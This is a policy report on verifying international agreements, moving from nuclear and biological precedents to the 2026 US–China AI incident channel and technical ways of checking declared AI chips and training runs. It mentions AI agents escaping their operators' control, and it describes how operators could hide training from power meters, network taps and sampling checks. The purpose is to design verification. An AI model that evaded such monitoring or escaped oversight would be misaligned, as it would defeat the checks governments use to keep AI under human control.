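In November 1990 the new presidents of Argentina and Brazil, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, renounced nuclear explosives of any kind and agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear materials. A treaty of July 1991 created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system. That December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that added international inspectors.

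ABACC's inspectors are mostly specialists from Brazil's and Argentina's nuclear programmes, so they know the technology and have a national interest in finding any problems in the other country. Brazil still wanted to keep some of its technology secret, however, and put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to hide their design. After a dispute in 2004, inspectors agreed to measure the uranium going in and out and check the visible pipes.

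The change of presidents seems to explain the inspections better than the decade of small gestures before them. The working group had given officials a habit of talking and a good idea of each other's plants, but five years of visits and statements had not produced regular inspections, although Alfonsín had favoured them from the start. They came within two years of Menem and Collor taking over. Both wanted foreign investment and technology, and suppliers increasingly refused to sell technology to countries without full safeguards. Collor also wanted to bring the armed forces' nuclear work under civilian control.

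Two other cases help separate the effect of CBMs from that of political change. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, even in years of crisis, but this has not led to inspections. South Africa had no comparable exchange with its neighbours, but it dismantled its six bombs, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and opened its sites to the IAEA as apartheid was ending. Verification therefore does not always follow from CBMs or depend on them.

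Neither comparison is perfect. India and Pakistan have fought several wars, whereas Brazil last fought an Argentine government in the 1850s. Most likely, political change explains why Argentina and Brazil accepted inspections when they did, and the earlier measures explain why they chose to inspect each other and could set up an agency so fast.

### Three inspections or seven

Even governments that want an agreement have to decide how much uncertainty about compliance they will accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismograph readings did not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States, which had once wanted as many as twenty, asked for seven.

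Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert, and that both were political judgements about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 suspicious tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret tests, and a visit always exposes a test. Three visits chosen at random would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about a 92% chance. If the state tested only once, the chances would fall to 15% and 35%.

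Seismology can improve those odds by ruling out more earthquakes, but whether 60% is enough depends on how much a few secret tests would help the other side and how badly exposure would hurt it. It also depends on domestic politics. Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate, where many members already thought seven inspections were too few, and Khrushchev had to persuade colleagues who regarded any inspector as a spy.

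The two sides never closed the gap, and they had other differences too. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations from a distance. It left out underground tests, which they could not verify, and both sides continued these for more than a quarter of a century. Rejecting an imperfect check thus left them with no limit on underground testing, although each might have been safer with a ban and a 60% chance of catching a cheat.

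### What biology lacked

Inspectors in all three systems had something physical to identify or count. Accounting works for plutonium because a plant's stock grows only if someone brings in or makes more. It would reveal far less about a vaccine plant than about a reactor, because bacteria multiply. A state can destroy the bacteria it has grown but keep a vial too small to matter in any stocktake, then use it to start a culture in a large fermenter within days.

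Negotiators had also settled what states must declare, and had given a permanent staff the legal right to check. The biological returns have neither binding thresholds nor inspectors. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and hopes that the counting of AI chips could develop in the same way. But such growth is not automatic, since the biological returns were weak when they began in 1987 and still are.

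Nuclear and chemical companies had reasons to accept intrusive inspections. Nuclear firms needed imported fuel and equipment, and suppliers made safeguards a condition of sale. The chemical treaty restricts trade in some listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and American chemical manufacturers helped to shape its inspection rules. Drug companies would have lost no comparable trade by staying out of a biological inspection system, and after the Pfizer visits they mostly saw the risk to their secrets.

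Inspectors report suspected violations of chemical and nuclear agreements to a council or board that can demand answers and refer the case to the UN, although little may follow, as Syria and North Korea show. States can also take complaints about biological weapons to the Security Council, as Russia did in 2022, but there is no standing inspectorate to investigate them first.

Pasechnik and Alibek gave Western governments more detail about undeclared work in Soviet biological laboratories than the IAEA had about Iraq before 1991. But Iraq had to admit inspectors because it had just lost a war, while Russia was able to keep them out and did so. Governments could still create a biological inspectorate, agree on what to declare and offer trade benefits to states that join. Its inspectors would have to rely less on measuring stocks than nuclear inspectors do, and more on records, interviews and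 whether the equipment suits the stated work.

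## What have states agreed to tell each other about AI?

States have so far agreed to tell each other very little about AI. As of early December 2026, no international agreement obliges a state to declare its AI models, data centres or military AI programmes to another state, and no foreign inspector has a right to see them. Governments have endorsed voluntary principles for their armed forces and sent the UN their opinions. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which is the closest that rivals have come to reporting to each other.

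### Principles for military AI

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published the final text that November. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, most of them American allies or partners, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states agree to review new AI capabilities for legality, test them throughout their working lives, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses such as weapons, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also agree to publish appropriate information about how they do this, but each state decides what is appropriate, and there is no standard reporting form or deadline.

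The same month, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action at The Hague. A similar number endorsed a more specific blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the resulting text, and the United States and China were not among them. The text encouraged states to share information on how they oversee military AI, where national security allows. Support may have fallen because the texts became more specific, though the change of government in Washington in 2025 probably mattered at least as much.

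The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others, which he published in 2025. That year the Assembly adopted a second resolution, which arranged informal discussions in Geneva in 2026, and another on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. Several nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Russia, opposed the nuclear resolution.

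A foreign ministry can learn another country's official policy from this. That helps partners who want to compare testing methods, but it does little to reassure a state that fears a rival, because the rival could easily publish a policy it doesn't follow.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Their officials had held one formal round of talks on AI, in Geneva that May.

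The statement is narrow enough that both sides can say what would break it. But the two governments exchange no information under it, and neither gave the other any way to check compliance. It also covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still read the radar data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response, leaving an officer a few minutes to approve it. Neither government is likely to have wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, so the promise was easy for both to make.

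### The agreement of September 2026

The incident channel began as an American proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Lonergan reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue in which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". The talks were part of wider trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid, in-depth and constructive.

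On 25 September Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet with three sentences on AI, and the Chinese government published its own three the next day.

The White House and Chinese versions, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and for "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". In the Chinese version, given in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they "agree on the establishment"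 of the dialogue and will hold the exchange "in November 2026".

The American and Chinese texts also use different names for the technology. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term. The Chinese text says "AI" throughout, so Beijing either understood the agreement differently or did not feel bound by it. The difference is probably harmless as long as both governments mean the same thing, but it could cause trouble if one of them later argued that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

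China's account of the presidents' meeting went a little further than either list. According to Lonergan, it said that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control. The White House's three sentences contain neither point.

According to Xinhua's list, the Chinese and American armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) also reported that work on the memorandum would speed up. Neither government has explained how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel. The armed forces would presumably have to handle an incident such as an AI-guided drone straying across a boundary, but the Treasury led the American side in setting up the AI channel.

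Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent wanted each government to have a way to alert the other quickly when one of its own country's models was involved in a serious incident. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that the two sides hoped to agree on major risks such as runaway agents, AI systems that act on their own and escape their operators' control.

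A government has a reason not to send a warning of this kind, because it has to admit that one of its companies, or its army, has lost control of something. The Biological Weapons Convention's form for reporting unusual disease outbreaks has the same weakness.

Some people on the Chinese side seem to have wanted firmer rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been very short and that the two countries would take up specifics in November. It suggests that the two sides first define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Agreeing on consequences would make reporting closer to an obligation than a courtesy. But the account does not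 speak officially for the government, and no American official has publicly proposed anything so strict.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent described his hopes for Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to compare how they evaluate advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command".

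The presidents met on 19 November, but it is unclear whether a session of the dialogue took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. It mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that a session had taken place or that the channel was working. Officials may have met quietly, or the presidents' conversation may have served as the exchange.

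The American side did announce one result. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If they did, the agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

There are reasons to be cautious about this agreement. Xinhua's report contains only Xi's general remark about human control and doesn't mention military decisions. Bessent described the agreement in two ways in the same interview, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a single target, but the second might let a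 commander approve an operation and then leave the choice of targets to software. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The table lists what all these measures have added to the information states exchange. Nobody checks any of it.

| Measure | Information that moves | Who receives it |
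|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Whatever each state considers appropriate about its policies | The public |
| REAIM texts, 2023–2026 | Views, and voluntary details of national oversight | Other governments |
| UN resolutions, 2024 and 2025 | Opinions and some national policies | The Secretary-General, who publishes them |
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | None beyond the promise | – |
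| US–China AI Dialogue, 2026 | Views on risks and benefits, perhaps testing methods | The other government |
| US–China incident channel, agreed in 2026 | Warnings of serious incidents, once it works | The other government |
| Human control of military decisions, announced by Washington in 2026 | None beyond the promise | – |

### Is this confidence-building?

Lonergan argues that people should judge the September agreement as a confidence-building measure that might lower the risk of accidental escalation, not as arms control. It restrains neither country's AI development, leaves the balance of power between them unchanged, and has no means of enforcement or verification. Both countries have a reason to want that risk lowered. They are competing hard over military AI, but both worry about its role in nuclear decisions, and China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen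 strategic miscalculation.

This seems the right standard, and by it the agreement is a reasonable start. The hotline of 1963 had no verification either.

But a hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. China has often suspended military contacts when relations are bad, which is when an incident channel would matter most. Kelly and colleagues call in their title for "a habit of talking", which three sentences in a fact sheet do not create.

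Another objection is that notification helps only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri makes this point in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), though he welcomes the channel as a good first step. He wants the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would be harder to agree on. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

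The channel could also give a guilty state a new excuse. Suppose one country's AI agent breaks into the other's power grid, and the first country uses the channel to warn that the agent escaped during a test. The warning might be true, or the government might have ordered the attack. The victim could not easily tell without the logs of the agent's instructions, which the agreement gives it no right to see. So the channel may calm a crisis that both sides want to end, but a warning sent through it is weak evidence of innocence.

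The US and China have continued to compete over AI. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and that Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" while praising the agreement. He argued that competition had no bearing on the agreement. His argument is plausible for a promise to keep a human involved in major operations, which does not reduce either side's lead, but less so for exchanging methods of testing advanced models.

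### Proposals for going further

Researchers had suggested more detailed measures well before the two governments met. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the American think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre worry that armed forces will rush unreliable systems into service, and that rival countries' uncrewed ships and aircraft will react to one another in ways nobody planned. One precedent they cite is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies promised not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships. A similar agreement could set rules for how autonomous vehicles behave near foreign forces. States could also mark such vehicles or keep them out of sensitive areas.

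Horowitz and Scharre also propose that nuclear powers keep strict human control over launch decisions and put no nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The second proposal is one of the few in this literature that would require a state to give something up. Russia would have to abandon Poseidon, the uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo it has been developing.

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California published the proceedings of a workshop on the general-purpose models that companies build. Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and their co-authors describe six kinds of measure:

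- crisis hotlines
- sharing reports of incidents
- published documents, such as system cards, on what a model can do and how its developer tested it
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content, which might expose a faked video of a missile launch
- joint exercises, including attempts by outside experts to make a model misbehave
- shared datasets and evaluations

Companies could carry out most of these measures themselves, which makes the measures quicker to start than a treaty. But a government may not feel bound by its companies' disclosures, and a company cannot speak for its government's plans.

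The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, returned to the subject in 2024 with a paper by Ioana Puscas on measures for AI from a multilateral perspective. There is a good case for including more states, because many armed forces will buy AI systems from abroad instead of building them, and their neighbours will have the same fears as the great powers. But agreement would be slower, since the REAIM summits show how hard it is to get 85 governments to agree on even a voluntary text.

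Britain made the newest proposal on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks are the most interesting part, because no existing measure includes any. The phrase could mean auditors examining companies, which several governments already favour, or outsiders examining what a government says about its own AI, which would be new.

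Most of these ideas would help prevent accidents. Only a few would tell a neighbour anything about intent.

| Proposal | Parts that would help prevent accidents | Parts that might say something about intent |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2021 | Rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles, markings, areas that vehicles avoid | No nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles |
| OpenAI and Berkeley, 2023 | Hotlines, incident reports, joint exercises, watermarks | System cards and shared evaluations, which mostly describe capability |
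| UNIDIR, 2024 | Regular contact among many states | National policies, if states exchange them |
| Manchester Compact, 2026 | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents | Independent checks, if they extend to governments |

The imbalance is unsurprising. A measure can reveal intent only if a hostile state would find it hard to accept, so diplomats who want a text that everyone can sign will tend to leave such measures out.

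### What a government can collect

Even a willing government can declare only what it knows, and private companies hold most of the relevant information. Governments solved a similar problem under the Chemical Weapons Convention by requiring companies by law to report to a national authority, which then reports to the inspectors. No such treaty covers AI, but three American states have begun to set up systems for companies to report to government.

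California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model that includes its intended uses. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models that they use only internally, which outsiders might otherwise not know about.

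New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers, which will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will start applying a similar law the same day. From 2028, Illinois will also require yearly independent audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls this requirement a first among the states.

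Washington could compile a modest annual declaration from these sources without passing a new law. The declaration could name the country's largest AI developers, attach their published frameworks, give the number and type of serious incidents, and later summarise auditors' findings. California's law allows officials to pass incident reports to the federal government. Such a declaration would contain more independent evidence than many biological declarations do, because companies face fines for false reports and auditors will have reviewed some of the claims.

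The deadlines suit the incident channel less well. If an agent escaped from a developer's servers on a Monday, New York might not hear until Thursday, and California might not hear for two weeks unless someone was in immediate danger. By then the agent could have caused damage in China. The US government would need either a shorter reporting deadline or an informal arrangement with a few companies.

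Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act first and build trust while the federal government moved more slowly. California can offer a model for other places, but the US Constitution bars individual states from making treaties, and a rival country is more interested in the Pentagon's plans than in California's.

The reporting laws are weakest on defence work. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and developers may remove details from their published documents to protect national security. Because of the revenue threshold, California requires no framework from a small defence contractor or from a military laboratory that trains its own model. The laws also do not require a list of customers, so the reports would not show which models an army uses or what it does with them.

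Rules elsewhere have similar gaps. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China requires companies to register many AI services before offering them to the public, but its rules on generative AI do not cover models that an institution develops and uses only in-house.

A declaration built from these laws would therefore describe a country's civilian AI industry fairly well but its military AI hardly at all. The biological forms have a section for biodefence, though states often fill it in badly. An AI declaration would need an equivalent section, and only defence ministries have the information to complete it.

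## How could a declaration about AI chips and training runs be checked?

No state has yet declared its AI chips or training runs to a rival, so the sample below is invented. It covers one data centre, and a full declaration would include a similar page for every large site.

| Entry | What the state declares | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One data centre, with its address | Satellite images, then a visit |
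| Chips | 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with serial numbers | A count on site, compared with the maker's sales records |
| Owner | A private cloud company, with a list of its largest customers | Company registers, purchase and customs records, rental contracts |
| Power capacity | 12 megawatts | The grid connection, cooling equipment and meter readings |
| Training runs above 10²⁵ operations | One, which used all the chips for 90 days from 10 January | Logs, power readings and a rerun of parts of the training |

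The threshold keeps small experiments out of the declaration. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which would ban training above a limit of between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The sample declaration sets its threshold at 10²⁵ and only requires runs above it to be reported.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for how much computing a cloud company's customer has used:

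computing = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in use

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a program achieves, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run. At 40%, ten thousand chips running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors could count the chips and time the run, but they would need the operator's help to work out the utilisation. If the operator claimed 12%, the calculated total would fall just below the threshold.

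### Finding the site and counting the chips

A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that it gets rid of the heat through rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside a fairly small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all those below, so a site with 10,000 H100s is just large enough to find. A site a tenth of that size has the same kind of chillers as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These limits come from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may do better.

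Once inside, inspectors could count the chips. This is easier than measuring plutonium, because chips are separate items and plutonium can get stuck in pipes. New chips are also fairly easy to track from the factory, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but has found the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

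Knowing who owns chips also reveals little about how they are used, because cloud companies rent out their chips. A customer could split a large training run among several providers so that none of them saw all of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the providers would have to share information to detect this.

### Six layers of evidence

The last entry is the hardest to check, because a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that a verifier would need to confirm:

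- the declared models and outputs came from the declared work
- those models, data and code have the properties that the rules require
- the known data centres did no other large-scale work
- there are no hidden data centres large enough to matter

A state that wants to cheat will fake whichever of the four claims is easiest, so strong evidence for three of them cannot make up for weak evidence for the remaining one. The second claim depends on testing models, but the other three are directly relevant to the sample declaration.

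Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle support all four claims. They drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and considered only computing work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

**Security features in the chips.** Many chips can already check at start-up that nobody has altered their basic software. They could also keep a signed log of the programs they run. Such a log is a form of attestation, or cryptographic evidence from hardware about which software or model it ran. Attestation could eventually leave less room for error than any other layer, but only if the manufacturer left no back door and nobody can extract the secret key that signs the log. Chinese inspectors would have little reason to believe this about an American chip. States might also have to replace older chips.

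A network tap, a device on the cables between chips, could copy the data they exchange, and analysts could compare it with the declared work. Some versions would work with existing chips. Both states would have to examine the device and be sure that the chips had no other way to communicate. When Baker and colleagues wrote, researchers had not yet worked out how to confirm from this traffic that a group of chips had done only the declared work.

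Power meters and other sensors would help estimate how much computing a site had done in total. A separate, secure group of chips would rerun samples of the declared work to confirm that the operator had described it accurately. If the declared work accounted for the whole total, the site would have had no computing left for undeclared work. This method has the same weakness as the accounting used for nuclear material, which is that a small diversion can fall within the measurement error.

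**Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence** are layers of verification that rely on people, and states could use them with little preparation. Running 10,000 chips for three months takes many engineers, any of whom might reveal it. How well these methods work depends on how many people know, how loyal they are and how well they lie. An intelligence agency may also be unable to show its evidence to anyone else.

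The layers are most useful in combination, as this table shows.

| What goes wrong | What might still reveal it |
|---|---|
| A back door lets chips produce false logs | Network traffic that the logs do not explain |
| Some data bypasses the network taps | Power readings that are too high for the declared work |
| A small job hides within the error of the power readings | Chip logs or network traffic |
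| The staff all keep quiet | The chips, taps and sensors |
| The whole site is secret, so it has no monitoring devices | A whistleblower, an interview or an intelligence agency |

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. A defector and a power meter do seem independent, but taps and sensors seem less so, because both are likely to need a secure group of chips to analyse the data. A state that tampered with those chips might defeat both layers at once. Baker and colleagues also expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, states could get around the three technical layers.

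### Sending inspectors when the technology is not ready

States that wanted an agreement soon could rely more on human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most of the technical methods needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace them. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This would require no new chips and would quickly verify the second entry in the sample declaration.

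Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. A group of modest data centres could then do the work of a large one, so Scher and Thiergart think monitors may have to cover sites with only about 5,000 chips.

They also suggest a simple way to make a site unsuitable for large training runs, which is to slow the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips must keep exchanging corrections to the model's weights, and for a model with 100 billion weights, one set of corrections can take up 200 gigabytes. Engineers could divide the site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer customers' questions, since a page of text takes only a few kilobytes, but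 they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not read any code. However, the limit would become less reliable as developers found ways to train with less communication.

The easiest thing to verify is that a chip is switched off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites confirming the shutdown, and that better tools would then let them reopen. Shutting data centres down would be a very expensive way to confirm one line of a declaration. Scher and Thiergart also openly assume that governments strongly want to cooperate, but the governments that most need reassurance are unlikely to start out that way.

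### Committing to a record without publishing it

An operator may be willing to keep a detailed log but unwilling to show it to a rival. A cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, partly solves this problem. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that produces the same string.

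On 1 May, for example, the operator could give inspectors the hash of its April log and keep the log itself. If the inspectors asked for the log in September, they could hash it and compare the two hashes to detect any change since May. The hash also hides the log's contents, provided nobody can guess them. A rival could hash every plausible number of chips until one matched, so the operator should add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

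The operator can also reveal a single record while keeping the rest secret. If the log has 10,000 records, the operator hashes each one with a random number, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it gives to the inspectors. To prove later that record 4,817 was in the log, it reveals that record, its random number and 14 of the intermediate hashes, which let the inspectors recompute the final hash. With a more elaborate technique called a zero-knowledge proof, the operator could show that all the records add up to less than 10²⁵ operations without revealing any of them.

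A hash proves only that the log has not changed, not that it was true when the operator wrote it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by taking the hashes from the data centre's own traffic. The proposed device sits on every cable that connects the chips to the outside world, hashes whatever passes through and sends the hashes to the inspectors. Glass splitters copy the light in the cables, so the operator can see everything the inspectors receive, and neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. The device also rewrites spare fields and adjusts the timing of messages, because an operator might otherwise use these to hide data.

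Inspectors could later pick some of the hashes and ask for the original data. The operator would send it to a secure facility, which would rerun the work and report whether it matched. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with little extra for parts. A device that could withstand a hostile state would presumably cost much more. The operator would also have to store all the original data, and somebody would have to watch the building for data leaving by other routes. Even then, the device is designed to stop the results of secret work from leaving, not to prevent the work.

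Training runs need a slightly different method. In the one that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records which data the program used next. An inspector can pick two consecutive snapshots and rerun the training between them to check whether the first leads to the second. The time this takes depends on how often the operator saves. With daily snapshots, rerunning one day of the sample run on 100 secure chips would take 100 days. With snapshots every ten minutes, rerunning one interval would take about 17 hours, but the operator would have far more snapshots to store.

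### Checking 300 chips out of 10,000

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose the operator has committed to a record for each of the 10,000 chips at the sample site, and that 100 of the chips did undeclared work. The inspectors choose 300 chips at random. Each of the 100 has a 97% chance of not being selected, so the chance that none of them is selected is about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5%. If a check always recognises undeclared work, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100.

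| Chips that did undeclared work | Chance that a check recognises it | Chance that 300 checks expose at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 95% |
| 100 | 50% | 78% |
| 10 | 100% | 26% |
| 10 | 50% | 14% |

The operator must commit to its records before the inspectors choose which ones to check, or it could alter those records first. If the operator might move undeclared work from chip to chip, inspectors should sample hours of chip time instead of whole chips.

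The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of records that are false, and the size of the site makes little difference. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would detect false reporting in 0.1% of records with 96% probability, however many records there were. Large violations can be found with far fewer checks. A secret run above the 10²⁵ threshold would need about 3,200 of the sample site's chips for the whole 90 days, and eight perfect checks would detect it with about 95% probability. In the same period, 100 chips could do only about a thirtieth of the threshold amount of computation. States that care only about very large runs therefore need few checks.

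None of these checks covers undeclared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on how chips are used reach only monitored chips, and that a state that wanted to cheat might use small secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that others could not rule out sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively hid them. Even the smallest of these could repeat the whole declared training run while inspectors confirmed every line of the sample declaration.

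The best remedy is probably to stop chips from reaching secret sites, since factories are easier to watch than warehouses. But that would not recover chips already missing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main challenges. No search can completely confirm that a state has no secret data centres, although finding one would disprove the claim.

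### What the prototypes can do so far

Much of the experimental work in 2026 has been on power readings, because inspectors can take them without seeing any code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil outside the circuit to record 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an AI chip. He treated training as prohibited and had a program learn what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering requests. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

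The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, sensors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to establish the true rate, however. Inspectors could also ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together, as they would in a large training run. A more serious weakness is that the program needs an honest recording to learn from. If the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the program could later miss hidden training with no sign that anything was wrong.

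Detecting a known kind of work is easier than putting an upper limit on how much work of any kind could be hidden. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the most hidden computation that power readings could not rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, this was 1.16 in the worst case, more than the full declared capacity, so the readings ruled out nothing. One way of disguising the work could hide at least 0.41. The figure fell to 0.059 when inspectors could also rerun the declared work and the operator faced the tightest restrictions considered.

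If those figures held for the sample site, 0.41 would be 4,100 chips, enough for a second training run above the threshold. The lower figure would be 590 chips, too few to complete such a run in 90 days. Power meters alone would therefore not support the last entry in the declaration, but power meters combined with reruns might.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports more encouraging results on the narrower task of finding training hidden among ordinary requests. Its test caught most hidden runs within a day. The best disguise still went undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model. Even an imperfect check can make cheating slower and more expensive, which leaves more time for other evidence to emerge.

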